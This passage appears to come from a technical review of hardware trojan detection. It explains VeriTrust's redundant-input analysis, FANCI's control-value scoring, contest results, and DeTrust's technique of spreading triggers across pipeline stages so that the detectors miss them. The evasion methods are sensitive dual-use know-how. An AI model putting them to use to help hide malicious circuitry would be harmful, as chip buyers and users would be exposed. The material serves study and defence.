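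Another option is to restrict the designs. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) covers only special-purpose circuits in which one computation does not influence the next, and in return guarantees detection however long and complex the trigger sequence is. Sturton and colleagues had similarly suggested proving the correctness of a few critical parts of a processor. A proof covering the logic that controls entry to supervisor mode would have exposed their own backdoor, without anyone having to verify the whole Leon3.

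Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2018) responded to a trojan that was supposed to defeat HaTCh by pointing out that it lay outside the class of trojans that HaTCh covers. That class requires a design whose output depends only on its input, and a specification that predicts this output exactly. The trojan leaks the bits of a secret key after scrambling them, so that they look like the random-seeming output an observer would expect anyway. Their reply is a sound defence of the theorem, but it doesn't justify the limits of the class, since a company buying an encryption block would want to catch that trojan too.

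## How does VeriTrust find inputs that a circuit could do without?

The trojans that escaped UCI had active internal wires, but their trigger inputs never affected the output during testing. An attacker cannot easily change this, because a trigger input that did would probably reveal the trojan. VeriTrust, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2013, therefore looks for unused inputs instead of unused circuits.

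### Breaking a function or adding one

Zhang and colleagues first classify trojans by their effect on the circuit's normal function. A bug-based trojan damages that function. In their example, a circuit should compute d1·d2, but someone adds an inverter to the d1 wire, so it computes (not d1)·d2. If d1 is permission and d2 is a request, as before, the circuit now grants requests only when permission is absent. The output is wrong whenever there is a request, so almost any set of tests would expose the change.

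A parasite-based trojan keeps the normal function and adds another beside it, as in the earlier example circuit, f = d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2. The normal function, d1·d2, needs a truth table with only four entries, but the extra inputs, t1 and t2, enlarge the table to sixteen. Twelve entries repeat the normal function, and the attacker can fill the other four, where t1 = t2 = 1, in any way. Almost all the trojans that Zhang and colleagues found in the literature were parasite-based, presumably because these are much easier to hide from tests.

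VeriTrust depends on the claim that every parasite-based trojan has at least one dedicated trigger input, which the normal function does not use. Without one, every input would belong to the normal function, which would then determine the correct value of every entry in the truth table. The trojan could do harm only by changing one of those values. The circuit would then lose part of its normal function, making the trojan bug-based rather than parasite-based.

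VeriTrust looks for such inputs only in the signals at the end of each block of combinational logic, where they enter a flip-flop or leave the chip. This is enough because a trojan that can change one signal can also change the signals which that signal drives, and by the same argument, those signals have a dedicated trigger input too.

### Leaving the untested entries blank

The method has three steps:

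1. Run the ordinary verification tests and record which truth-table entries they exercise. If the tests pass, treat those entries as clean.
2. Leave every other entry blank, so that it may be either 0 or 1. Engineers call such an entry a "don't-care".
3. Check whether some way of filling the blanks would make an input irrelevant. An input that passes this check is redundant, and VeriTrust treats it as a possible trigger input.

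Suppose the tests of the example circuit exercise all twelve entries in which the trigger is off. The defender then has this table:

| t1, t2 | d1=0, d2=0 | d1=0, d2=1 | d1=1, d2=0 | d1=1, d2=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | blank | blank | blank | blank |

Filling the bottom row with 0, 0, 0, 1 makes all four rows the same. The output is then d1·d2, regardless of t1 and t2. No way of filling the blanks would make d1 or d2 irrelevant, because each of them changes the output in the tested entries.

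The general proof takes one line of algebra. Let f_n be the normal function and f_m the malicious one. C_m is 1 when the trigger condition holds, and C_n is 1 when it does not. The infected signal is

f = C_n·f_n + C_m·f_m.

The entries under C_m are blank, so we may write f_n there in place of f_m:

f′ = C_n·f_n + C_m·f_n = (C_n + C_m)·f_n = f_n.

The last step works because either C_n or C_m is always 1. Since f_n does not use the dedicated trigger inputs, they drop out.

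The defender doesn't know which blanks belong to a trojan, but doesn't need to. If the trojan stayed dormant, all its entries are among the blanks. Additional blanks can only make more inputs redundant, which causes false positives. Suppose the tests also never include a request without permission. In every entry they do exercise, f equals d2, so by the same rule the function could do without d1, and this legitimate permission input would become a suspect too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that incomplete tests may lead VeriTrust to flag harmless inputs but never to miss a dedicated trigger input.

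This removes the weakness that Sturton and colleagues exploited in UCI. Four tests were enough to hide their two-multiplexer circuit from UCI. VeriTrust would flag the circuit even if the tests covered all twelve entries with the trigger off, because t1 and t2 would still be redundant.

VeriTrust also depends less than UCI on how an attacker wires the gates. Zhang and colleagues draw two circuits that compute the same infected function, and UCI catches only one of them. Both circuits have the same truth table, so the argument about blanks applies to both.

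The same method works on triggers that build up over time, such as a counter. When the counter reaches its limit, it typically switches on a dedicated wire that feeds the block of logic the trojan attacks. If the tests end before then, the wire stays at 0 and isn't needed to explain the block's tested behaviour. The defender can therefore flag the wire without running the counter to its limit.

### Recording terms instead of entries

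A block with 30 inputs has more than a billion truth-table entries, far too many to record for every signal on a chip. VeriTrust's tracer, which runs alongside the simulation, keeps a more compact record.

Any combinational function can be written as an OR of products, such as d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2. Each product covers the truth-table entries in which it equals 1, so d1·d2 covers four entries and t1·t2·d2 covers two. The same function can also be written as an AND of sums, d2·(d1 + t1)·(d1 + t2), where each sum covers the entries in which it equals 0. The tracer records whether the tests have exercised each product and each sum, which for this circuit means five terms instead of sixteen entries. It tracks both forms because some trojans produce a wrong 1, which is covered by a product, and others produce a wrong 0, which is covered by a sum.

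Zhang and colleagues show that grouping never puts a harmful entry in the same term as a normal one, so a test of the normal entry cannot make the harmful one look clean. Two entries can merge into one term only if they have the same output and differ in a single input. In the example, the harmful entry is the request without permission at t1 = t2 = 1, where the output is 1. Changing either trigger input leads to a normal entry where the output is 0, so the two cannot merge. The harmful entry can merge only with others in the bottom row, such as the permitted request, where the output is also 1. That merger gives the product t1·t2·d2.

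The shortcut relies on the tests never reaching the trigger. For example, a test with all four inputs at 1 makes t1·t2·d2 equal to 1, but the output is correct because the request is permitted. The tracer would mark the product as exercised and miss the trojan. A full record of entries, however, would still have a blank where the harm occurs, and t1 and t2 would still be redundant. Zhang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that a test catches any trojan it triggers.

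To save time, the tracer periodically stops tracking terms that the tests have exercised. It also drops the remaining terms of any signal that VeriTrust has found to be clean.

### Three checkers

After the tests, some signals still have unexercised terms. VeriTrust checks whether leaving those terms blank makes any input redundant. An exact check can be slow for a signal with many inputs, so VeriTrust uses three checkers, starting with the fastest.

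The first deletes the unexercised terms and looks at which inputs have disappeared from the formula. Deleting t1·t2·d2 from the example leaves d1·d2, with no t1 or t2. The result depends on how someone happened to write the formula, however. The same truth table also fits

f = (not t1)·d1·d2 + (not t2)·d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2.

Deleting the last product now leaves two products that still mention t1 and t2, so the first checker finds nothing.

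The second checker gives the function and its blanks to a logic synthesis tool, which looks for a simpler equivalent circuit. If an input is missing from the new circuit, it was redundant. This usually works for formulas like the one above, since the tool can fill the blanks to recover d1·d2. But synthesis tools use shortcuts to save time and may overlook the simplest circuit, so a redundant input can remain in the new circuit.

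The third checker tests the inputs of the unexercised terms one at a time to see whether changing each one could ever change a non-blank output. It finds every redundant input but is the slowest.

VeriTrust marks a signal as suspicious as soon as one checker finds a redundant input, then moves on to the next signal. It declares a signal free of trojans only if all three checkers find nothing. The signals that take the most computation to check are therefore mostly harmless, since the first checker usually catches a signal with an obvious trigger input.

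### Thirty-three trojans in one design

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriTrust and UCI on the same 33 trojans. They used a new host design because the original circuits lacked the verification tests that both methods need. The host had an OpenRISC processor and several peripherals, including serial, USB and network controllers. Twenty-five of the trojans waited for a particular pattern or sequence, and eight counted events. One trojan counted certain instructions and then replaced the processor's instructions with sleep commands. Another waited for specific data to arrive through the serial port and then blocked transmission.

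The researchers counted a trojan as detected if any part of its trigger or payload appeared on the list of suspects after all 17 tests.

| Trojans | Number | Found by UCI | Found by VeriTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, usual style | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Source code, built to evade UCI | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Gate level, not rebuilt | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gate level, rebuilt to evade UCI | 4 | 0 | 4 |

VeriTrust found all 33 trojans and UCI found 19. UCI caught two of the evasive trojans, but only because the testing was not thorough. In each, a wire that signalled part of the trigger condition happened never to change during the tests. Code coverage measures do not apply to the gate-level trojans, and they did about as badly as UCI on the evasive source-code trojans.

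The perfect score is less informative than it looks, because all 33 trojans had dedicated trigger inputs and the theory had already predicted that VeriTrust would find them. The experiment mainly confirms that the compressed records and the three checkers work on a design of realistic size. Haider and colleagues argue more generally that a low miss rate on a small, fixed set of publicly known trojans is no guarantee, since attackers have repeatedly designed new ones to get around each defence.

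VeriTrust began with far fewer suspects than UCI, because a design has far fewer flip-flop inputs and outputs than pairs of connected signals. But its list shrank more slowly as the tests ran. UCI can discard a pair the first time the two values differ, whereas VeriTrust can discard a signal only after the tests have exercised enough of its terms. After the 17th test, VeriTrust's list was still shorter, but the two were of the same order of magnitude.

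VeriTrust has no equivalent of BlueChip, so engineers then have to examine every suspect. But the finished chip needs no extra circuitry and runs no slower. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many suspects a verification team can inspect.

Without the regular removal of terms, simulation with VeriTrust took about 4.25 times as long as it did with no trojan detection. With regular removal, all 17 tests together took about 35% longer. On the gate-level design, UCI was slower than VeriTrust even when the researchers regularly removed its discarded pairs, because it had so many more pairs to follow.

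In the 2015 journal version, Zhang and colleagues again report that VeriTrust detected every trojan they evaluated, but the abstract omits the 2013 claim that existing solutions could not do this. It also limits the comparison of wiring styles to methods based on UCI. A likely reason is that FANCI had appeared in the meantime and had also caught the trojans in the public Trust-Hub collection.

### How far the guarantee reaches

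In 2013 Zhang and colleagues wrote that VeriTrust is guaranteed to detect parasite-based trojans. They list several limitations in an appendix but understate how serious some of them are.

Like UCI, VeriTrust depends on honest tests and on engineers noticing when a test activates a trojan. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tests can overlook malicious behaviour, and they recommend reviewing the tests for such gaps. They are not very worried, because an attacker would not usually rely on careless verification. But careful engineers can also miss a trojan like the one in Fern and Cheng's queue, which acted only where the specification did not define the output. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, gives further examples in communication controllers, encryption blocks and the buses that connect the parts of a chip, and notes that trojans of this kind do not need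 a rare trigger.

Such a trojan undermines the first step of VeriTrust. The tests exercise its entries and no check fails, so VeriTrust treats the entries as clean. The trojan's inputs also visibly affect the output, so they are not redundant. Later methods target such trojans specifically. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, 2023) describes a way to detect trojans in bought-in blocks with ordinary verification tools, and reports success both on Trust-Hub trojans and on trojans hidden in don't-care behaviour.

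Requiring a dedicated trigger input excludes all bug-based trojans. Zhang and colleagues consider these a small threat, because they survive only if verification is incomplete, and the attacker does not control the tests. This is convincing for the inverter, which makes two of the four entries in its table wrong, but much less so for a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers and gives a wrong product for just one pair. There are 2^64 possible pairs, so random tests are as unlikely to find the wrong one as to hit a 64-bit trigger. VeriTrust would not flag the circuit, because every input bit affects many other products. The same paper argues that attackers can easily hide a trigger in the huge number of states a circuit can have, and this applies to ordinary inputs as well.

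The proof that parasite-based trojans have dedicated trigger inputs is sound, but it assigns every other functional trojan to the bug-based class and does not show that those trojans are easy to find. A defender can also try to prove formally that the multiplier always multiplies correctly. This would expose a bug-based trojan, because such a trojan breaks the specified function, and the specification for the proof is short.

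VeriTrust also misses trojans that are always on and leave every output value unchanged. For instance, an attacker could add pairs of inverters to a path to delay its signals. The truth table stays the same, so VeriTrust has nothing to find. Zhang and colleagues think such changes are hard to make at the design stage because the tools that later optimise the circuit may remove them.

The least visible assumption behind VeriTrust's guarantee is that the trigger reaches the attacked block on a wire that does nothing else there. VeriTrust studies one block of combinational logic at a time, and judges whether an input is redundant only within that block. The inputs are often the outputs of flip-flops that other blocks feed, so the trigger may have mixed with normal signals one clock cycle earlier. The definition of a parasite-based trojan allows this, but the list of limitations does not mention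 it. A year later, in *DeTrust*, Zhang and colleagues used this possibility to get trojans past their own method.

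## How does FANCI measure influence without running any tests?

UCI and VeriTrust depend on verification tests. A company that buys a circuit block may receive no tests, or may receive tests that a malicious supplier prepared. In 2013, Waksman and two colleagues at Columbia University published FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification), which needs only the netlist. FANCI calculates how strongly each signal influences the wires it feeds, and flags wires whose inputs have almost no influence.

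### The control value

FANCI measures an input's influence on an output by its control value, which is the fraction of all possible settings of the other inputs for which flipping that input changes the output. A value of 0 means that the input never affects the output, and a value of 1 means that flipping it always changes the output.

In the example circuit, f = d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2, the other three inputs have eight settings:

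| Input | Flipping it changes f when | Settings (out of 8) | Control value |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | t2 = 1, d2 = 1 and d1 = 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| t2 | t1 = 1, d2 = 1 and d1 = 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| d1 | d2 = 1, and t1 and t2 are not both 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| d2 | d1 = 1, or t1 and t2 are both 1 | 5 | 0.625 |

Zhang and colleagues give the same four values in *DeTrust*, with a mean of 0.3125. The trigger inputs have the lowest value, 0.125, which is not very low because a two-wire trigger is not very rare. Each additional trigger wire halves the value, because one more wire has to be 1 before t1 can affect the output. With 64 trigger wires, the value would be 2^-65, or about 3 in 10^20.

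Mathematicians who study Boolean functions (functions whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1) already knew the control value as influence. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) defines the influence of a bit as the probability that flipping it changes the function's output. In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2021) often treats such functions as voting rules, where an input's influence is the chance that one voter decides the election.

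An input can have a strong influence even when a circuit has many inputs. In a majority vote among 101 inputs, each has an influence of about 0.08. If the output instead indicates whether the number of 1s is odd, each input has an influence of 1. In an AND gate with 101 inputs, each has an influence of only 2^-100, because the other hundred must all be 1 for it to affect the output. Most triggers behave like the AND gate, as do circuits that detect one particular value.

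### Why a rare signal has weak inputs

An attacker who wants to escape ordinary tests needs a trigger wire that is almost always 0. Each input to such a wire must have little influence on it, because an input's influence is at most twice the probability of the rarer output (an exercise in O'Donnell).

If the output is 1 in a fraction p of the truth table's rows, flipping any one input changes the output in at most a fraction 2p of the rows. To prove this, we sort the rows into pairs that differ only in that input. Flipping the input changes the output only if one row of the pair has a 1 and the other a 0, so each such pair contains exactly one of the rows where the output is 1. There are half as many pairs as rows, so the fraction of pairs in which the output changes is at most 2p.

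For example, a wire that signals a match with a 64-bit key equals 1 in a fraction 2^-64 of its truth table's rows, so none of its inputs can have a control value above 2^-63. Each input of a 64-input AND gate has exactly this control value.

Waksman proves a similar theorem for combinational circuits and concludes that an attacker who makes a trigger rarer also makes it easier for FANCI to find. The theorem guarantees at least one weak input, while the argument above is a little stronger because it shows that every input of the trigger wire is weak. In both versions, "rare" means rare among the rows of a truth table, with each row counted equally, although on a working chip some rows occur constantly and others never occur.

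### An ordinary multiplexer and a malicious one

Waksman gives the example of a four-way multiplexer, in which two selection bits decide which of four data inputs reaches the output. Each data input affects the output only when the selection bits choose it, so its control value is 0.25. Each selection bit affects the output when the two data inputs it is choosing between differ, which happens half the time, so its control value is 0.5.

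The malicious version has 64 extra inputs. If they match a specific key, the output switches to a value the attacker wants. Flipping one of these inputs can affect the output only if the other 63 already match, so each control value is at most about 2^-63, or one in nine billion billion.

The control values of the original six inputs hardly change, but the list now has 70 entries, and 64 of them are nearly zero. The mean falls from 0.33 to 0.03, and the median from 0.25 to almost zero.

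### From control values to a list of suspects

FANCI repeats this analysis throughout the netlist:

1. For each wire that leaves a gate, trace back through the combinational logic to find the signals it depends on.
2. Estimate the control value of each of those signals on the wire.
3. Combine the control values into a single score.
4. Flag the wire if its score is below a chosen threshold.

Checking internal wires lets FANCI catch faults that it would miss by checking only the outputs. For example, the multiplier described earlier gives a wrong product for just one pair of 32-bit numbers, and VeriTrust would miss this fault. FANCI would not find anything odd about the output wires either, because each input bit strongly affects the product. But a designer would normally build the fault with an internal wire that becomes 1 only for the chosen pair. The inputs of that wire have control values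 of 2^-63, so FANCI would flag the wire.

Waksman tried four ways of scoring a wire. The first two are the mean and the median of its control values. The median can overlook a few weak inputs among many strong ones, while the mean is more sensitive to them. The third requires both to be low, to reduce false positives. The fourth, triviality, is the fraction of truth-table rows in which the wire is 1, or in which it is 0 if it is usually 1.

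These scores flag different parts of a trojan. In the malicious multiplexer, the mean and the median flag the output because most of its inputs are weak. Triviality misses the output, which is still 1 about half the time, but flags the internal wire that signals a match with the key. In Waksman's experiments, too, the mean and median mostly found payload wires, while triviality mostly found trigger wires. An engineer who uses both kinds of score therefore gets a clearer idea of where the trojan begins and ends.

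The threshold is harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues note that a high threshold flags many harmless wires and a low one may miss a trojan, and the survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) lists the same trade-off. In the small circuits above, the example trojan has a mean of 0.3125 and the harmless four-way multiplexer has a mean of 0.333, so a threshold between them would have to be very precise. Both have a median of exactly 0.25, so no threshold on the median could separate them.

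FANCI is guaranteed to flag logic only if it scores below the threshold, although Waksman writes that the guarantee covers any stealthy combinational logic. The choice of threshold matters less for triggers long enough to escape testing, because they score far below most ordinary logic.

### Why the samples can miss the trigger

The malicious multiplexer has 70 inputs, so its truth table has 2^70 rows, too many to go through. FANCI therefore estimates each control value from a random sample. To measure each input's influence in the experiments, Waksman used 2^15 = 32,768 random settings of the other inputs. FANCI calculates the output for each setting with the measured input at 0 and again with it at 1, then counts how often the two results differ.

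For an ordinary input this gives a good estimate. If the true control value is 0.25, the typical sampling error is about 0.0024. For one bit of the 64-bit key, the chance that any of the 32,768 samples reveals an effect is at most

2^15 / 2^63 = 2^-48,

or about 4 in 10^15. FANCI will almost certainly estimate the control value as 0.

Unlike an ordinary test, FANCI can find a trojan without activating it. An estimate of 0 is a warning sign because it means the input made no difference in tens of thousands of random settings.

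An ordinary input is very unlikely to get an estimate of 0 by bad luck. An input with a control value of 0.001 would have no effect in any of the 32,768 samples with a probability of

0.999^32,768 ≈ 6 in 10^15.

However, the estimate will usually be 0 both for an input that matters once in a million settings and for one that matters once in nine billion billion, so it can't be used to distinguish them. An engineer would have reason to inspect either.

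Small samples cause more false alarms. With 100 samples, an input with a control value of 0.01 would get an estimate of 0 more than a third of the time. When Waksman varied the sample size on one benchmark, larger samples removed such errors up to a point and then made little difference. The remaining false positives were harmless logic with inputs that really are weak.

FANCI chooses the rows uniformly at random, so an attacker cannot predict which ones it will use. Waksman argues that any other way of choosing them would help the attacker. But because FANCI needs no tests, attackers can run it on their own trojans before delivering them, as Zhang and colleagues observe. To check a trojan against UCI or VeriTrust, they would have to guess which tests the defender will run.

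### The circuits that defeated UCI

The circuits that Sturton and colleagues built to escape UCI have internal wires that change during ordinary tests without affecting the output. FANCI measures how often an input affects the output, so this activity does not change its result.

Two inverters in series are harmless, but UCI would flag them because their input and output always carry the same value. FANCI would not, because flipping the input always flips the output, which gives the input a control value of 1.

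In Sturton and colleagues' two-multiplexer circuit, flipping t1 changes the output f only when t2 = 1 and d1 = 0. This is true in two of the eight settings of the other three inputs, so t1 has a control value of 0.25, as does t2. The ordinary inputs, d1 and d2, each have a control value of 0.5. The mean is 0.375, which is higher than the harmless four-way multiplexer's, so FANCI would miss this small version at any practical threshold.

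Ordinary tests would soon expose that version, though. In the wider versions that an attacker would need, each added trigger bit halves the control values:

| Trigger bits | Control value of each trigger bit | Mean over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.000015 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 5 × 10^-20 | 0.015 |

Waksman concludes that FANCI's probability of catching these circuits approaches 1 as the trigger gets longer. The argument is based on the truth table rather than experiments, but it is convincing for triggers made of combinational logic.

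### Results on 18 benchmarks

Waksman tested FANCI on 18 trojans from the public Trust-Hub collection. With each of the four scores, FANCI flagged at least one wire in every trojan, which was enough for the researchers to work out what the trojan did.

| Host design | Trojans | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RS232 (a small serial-port controller) | 11 | about 8% |
| s15850 | 1 | under 1% |
| s35932 | 3 | under 1% |
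| s38417 | 3 | under 1% |

As the designs got larger, the number of false positives stayed roughly the same, so the false-positive rate fell. Triviality produced the fewest false positives and the median the most, but the differences were small. A false-positive rate of 1% means someone has to review about 1% of the design in detail.

The RS232 trojans were also harder for FANCI to detect because they were not very well hidden. Some had about a one-in-a-million chance of going off on a random input, so ordinary testing might well have found them. In the other three designs, the chances ranged from one in several million to about one in 2^150. FANCI had less trouble separating these rarer triggers from normal logic, as the theory predicts.

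Eighteen successes out of 18 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the trojans are in only four designs, and 11 are in the same one. Researchers who still use Trust-Hub have to account for this overlap. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) groups its results by host design to remove the most obvious form of reuse, but warns that benchmarks may also share unrecorded library cells or ready-made blocks.

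Waksman also ran FANCI on a trojan-free processor core that a program called FabScalar had generated. The core had 56 modules, averaging about 1,900 wires each. FANCI analysed 54 of them and flagged nothing using either the mean or triviality. In one typical module, no wire had a triviality below 0.01, and many had values near 0.5 or 0.25.

The other two modules were too large to finish. Waksman estimated that they would take 3,000 to 10,000 hours on one laptop core, though a company could spread the work over many machines. Most of the benchmark runs took between a few minutes and an hour. The thesis describes the running time as roughly proportional to the number of gates, but that cannot hold for every design, because the largest FabScalar module had about 39,000 wires, some twenty times the average, and needed far more than twenty times as long.

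### Legitimate logic that rarely acts

Some harmless circuits have weak inputs because they exist to deal with rare events. Waksman gives several examples:

- A divider may raise an exception only when the divisor is zero. For a 32-bit divisor, that is one value in about four billion.
- A performance counter may signal an overflow after 2^32 events. The logic looks just like a trojan that waits for a counter to reach its limit.
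- The most significant bit of any large counter changes only after a very long count.
- A content-addressable memory, which finds stored data by its value, compares each stored item with the search value. With 32-bit values, two random values match about once in four billion comparisons.

FANCI cannot separate such circuits from trojans by their control values. Waksman imagines a divider with a trojan that triggers when a program divides by seven. The logic that detects a seven has the same control values as the logic that detects a zero, so FANCI would probably flag both. An engineer reading the code would expect the check for zero but could not explain the check for seven.

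FANCI depends on good documentation. Waksman expects experienced engineers to recognise exceptions and counters easily, which seems reasonable for a divider but less certain for an unfamiliar block whose supplier also wrote the documentation. The absence of false positives on FabScalar does not settle the question. If exception logic and counters do look like triggers, the result suggests that this research core contained few of them, or that the threshold was low enough to exclude them.

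The thesis is also inconsistent about memories that search by value. Waksman says in one place that FANCI will flag a group of weak wires for each cell, and that an engineer will recognise the repeated pattern. Elsewhere, the thesis says that such memories cause no false positives because none of the identical comparators stands out. The published algorithm compares each score with a fixed threshold, so a thousand identical comparators would all fall below it and be flagged, though their similarity can help the engineer recognise them.

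An attacker could also try to hide a trojan among false positives by adding thousands of harmless circuits that resemble triggers. Waksman thinks the extra area and the circuits' lack of apparent purpose would reveal the attempt.

### The 2013 contest

The trojans in benchmarks predate FANCI. To test it against attackers who knew about it, its inventors invited student teams to defeat it at the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes the results. Eleven teams reached the final that November, according to *2013 CSAW ESC Finalists* (2013), a news item from the University of Central Florida.

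The contest was demanding but not independent. The Polytechnic Institute of New York University, or NYU-Poly (2013), announced that a Columbia group led by Simha Sethumadhavan, one of FANCI's inventors, would provide the defence, so the people who built FANCI also ran it and interpreted its output. NYU-Poly reported that Columbia co-sponsored the contest as well.

The attackers could create any digital designs, with one trojan in each. The original limit was 10,000 gates, but the organisers accepted larger designs and some without source code or a specification. The defenders had about three days for all the submissions and spent roughly an hour examining FANCI's results for each design. An undetected trojan earned from one point, if it was frequently active, to five, if it could pass high-quality testing.

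FANCI caught every stealthy trojan but missed most of the frequently active ones. The three teams the judges ranked highest show where it did well and where it struggled.

UCF's stealthy trojan stayed dormant until a source of pseudo-random numbers produced a specific 66-bit code. Waksman and colleagues note that FANCI might have missed the trojan if it had looked only at how the module's inputs affect its outputs. FANCI checks internal wires, so it easily found the 66-input AND gate that detected the code.

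The same team built two frequently active trojans that FANCI did not detect. One responded to the reset signal, which returns a circuit to its starting state. The other was active only on the negative edge of the clock, when the signal falls from 1 to 0. Neither condition is rare in a truth table, so the trojans had no weak inputs. An ordinary test could expose both if it checked the circuit's behavior at those moments, but Waksman and colleagues warn that a hasty tester may pay little attention to the reset and clock signals.

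The winning team, from New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, attacked three circuits used in cryptography. The defenders examined one trojan during the contest and two afterwards, and detected all three. One trojan counted the 1s in its input. Random inputs usually have about as many 1s as 0s, so an extreme count is rare, and FANCI flagged the logic that did the counting. Another trojan received its code one bit at a time on the negative clock edge, which would have made it hard to find by testing. FANCI ignores timing and still detected the trigger logic. Two of the three trojans took considerable manual work to track down.

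A team from the University of Texas at Tyler built the trojan that was hardest for FANCI to detect. It was in a stream cipher, a circuit that encrypts data as it arrives. The trojan went off often, though not always, and the design was heavily pipelined, with roughly one flip-flop between every two complex gates in its critical parts. Pipelining divides a computation into stages separated by flip-flops, usually so that a chip can run at a higher clock speed. An engineer looking at the netlist could see at once that something was wrong, but would have had difficulty finding out what the trojan did.

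Pipelining is awkward for FANCI because a truth table describes only combinational logic. The contest version of the program mostly stopped at flip-flops, so it analysed each stage separately. Waksman and colleagues would prefer to treat a flip-flop as a plain wire, so that an attacker cannot hide a trigger by inserting flip-flops. In Waksman's account of the benchmark tests, FANCI did treat them this way. However, many circuits, including counters, feed their outputs back to their inputs, so treating every flip-flop as a wire creates loops that the program has to break before it can calculate a truth table.

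Waksman and colleagues conclude that engineers should use FANCI together with testing. Testers could assume that FANCI will find anything stealthy, and could spend their time on trojans that are active more often, including those that depend on resets and clock edges.

A rough calculation suggests that an attacker who makes a trigger rare enough to escape random testing exposes it to FANCI. Suppose a trigger activates on a fraction p of random inputs. If p is one in 100,000, a million random tests will almost certainly activate it. If p is one in a billion, those tests will probably miss it, but every input of the trigger wire then has a control value of at most two in a billion, which FANCI will almost certainly estimate as 0. Between these values, at around one in a million, both methods have a reasonable chance of success.

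The calculation assumes that the tests exercise the same inputs as the truth table and check the results, but UCF's two frequently active trojans relied on signals that testers may neglect. It also assumes that the whole trigger appears in a single truth table, but the Texas team's pipelined cipher spread its logic over many small ones.

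## How were VeriTrust and FANCI evaded, and what can still be guaranteed?

The Texas team's cipher gave FANCI trouble because flip-flops divided its logic into many small truth tables. A year after that contest, Zhang and colleagues published DeTrust, a general method of hiding trojans that exploits the same weakness. It defeated FANCI and also VeriTrust, which Zhang's own group had designed.

### A trigger that no single block contains

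Both detectors analyze each stage of combinational logic between flip-flops separately, as if its inputs came from outside the chip. A DeTrust trojan spreads its trigger over several stages and mixes it with normal logic. When a stage contains only a small part of the trigger, only a few other wires need specific values for an input to affect the output, so FANCI computes ordinary control values for that stage.

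The mixing defeats VeriTrust because the wire that brings the trigger to the attacked block also carries information that the normal function needs. The wire therefore affects the output during the tests and is not redundant. The trojan still has dedicated trigger inputs in the circuit as a whole, but not in any block that VeriTrust examines.

### What the detectors missed

To measure the effect on FANCI, Zhang and colleagues placed a trojan based on Sturton and colleagues' supervisor-mode backdoor in each of five circuits. They used as many samples as Waksman had. The trojans' signals scored about 0.1, a hundred times the suggested threshold of 0.001, so FANCI did not flag them.

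A defender could raise the threshold until FANCI catches the trojan, but the list of suspects then becomes very long:

| Circuit | Gates | Trojan gates | Harmless wires flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| s15850 | 10,369 | 148 | 34.8% |
| s38417 | 24,370 | 148 | 34.2% |
| s38584 | 21,066 | 148 | 30.8% |
| wb_conmax | 75,352 | 178 | 40.1% |
| OpenRISC | 143,172 | 184 | 44.1% |

Waksman had reported false-positive rates below 1% for the Trust-Hub trojans in s15850 and s38417. With the DeTrust trojans in the same two designs, engineers would have to inspect about a third of the wires.

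These figures are for a version of FANCI that stops at flip-flops. The version that treats them as plain wires might have caught more, but it would also have had the drawbacks of analysing several stages together.

To evade UCI and VeriTrust, which depend on tests, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ten known trojans in the OpenRISC processor, seven from Trust-Hub and three from the papers on the Leon3. The trojans kept their original trigger conditions and malicious behaviour. The researchers used five of the processor's 17 tests while building the trojans and kept the other twelve for the evaluation. None of the twelve activated a trojan, and at the end neither UCI nor VeriTrust flagged any part of one.

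This result is more convincing because the attackers had not fitted their trojans to the twelve held-back tests. UCI and VeriTrust flagged some of the trojans when run on fewer than four tests, but their lists of flagged items were then much longer. Later, *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) automated evasion with reinforcement learning and got trojans past eight other detection techniques, all designed to catch trojans added at the factory.

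### Looking across several stages at once

A defender could respond by analysing the stages together. Zhang and colleagues describe copying the combinational logic once for each clock cycle and connecting the copies with plain wires in place of the flip-flops, which produces one large combinational circuit that contains the whole trigger. In one of their examples, each trigger input then has a control value of about 1 in 2^63, which FANCI would flag. VeriTrust would also work again, because the entries in which the whole trigger fires stay blank during testing.

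The defender does not know how many stages the trigger covers and has to try one, two, three and so on. If each signal depends on ten signals from the stage before, it could depend on 100 signals from two stages back and 1,000 from three stages back. Its truth table would grow from about a thousand rows to about 10^30 and then 10^301. The tables grow more slowly in real circuits because signals overlap, but Zhang and colleagues still consider the full analysis infeasible for large designs. In the worst case, it means checking every state of the circuit.

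FANCI avoids some of this work by sampling a fixed number of rows regardless of table size, but false positives are probably a more serious problem. Over several stages, an ordinary input can affect a distant output only if many other signals let its effect through, so legitimate inputs also get very low control values. VeriTrust has a similar problem because the tests cover a much smaller share of the combined function, so many useful inputs look redundant. Zhang and colleagues raise these objections on theoretical grounds and report no measurements of either extended method.

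One proposal is to concentrate on a chip's most critical parts, such as the encryption module. Engineers would first use information-flow checks, which trace how data can travel through a design, to find the circuitry that could affect this module. They would then run the extended detectors on that circuitry alone. If it was still too large, they could divide it further, for example into a key generator and a random number generator, and check the connections between the pieces.

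This narrows the search, but someone has to decide in advance what an attacker would want to damage. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to make that decision systematically. The approach may also help less with a processor than with an encryption block, because much of a processor can affect whether a program gains supervisor privileges.

### A class of trojans with a guarantee

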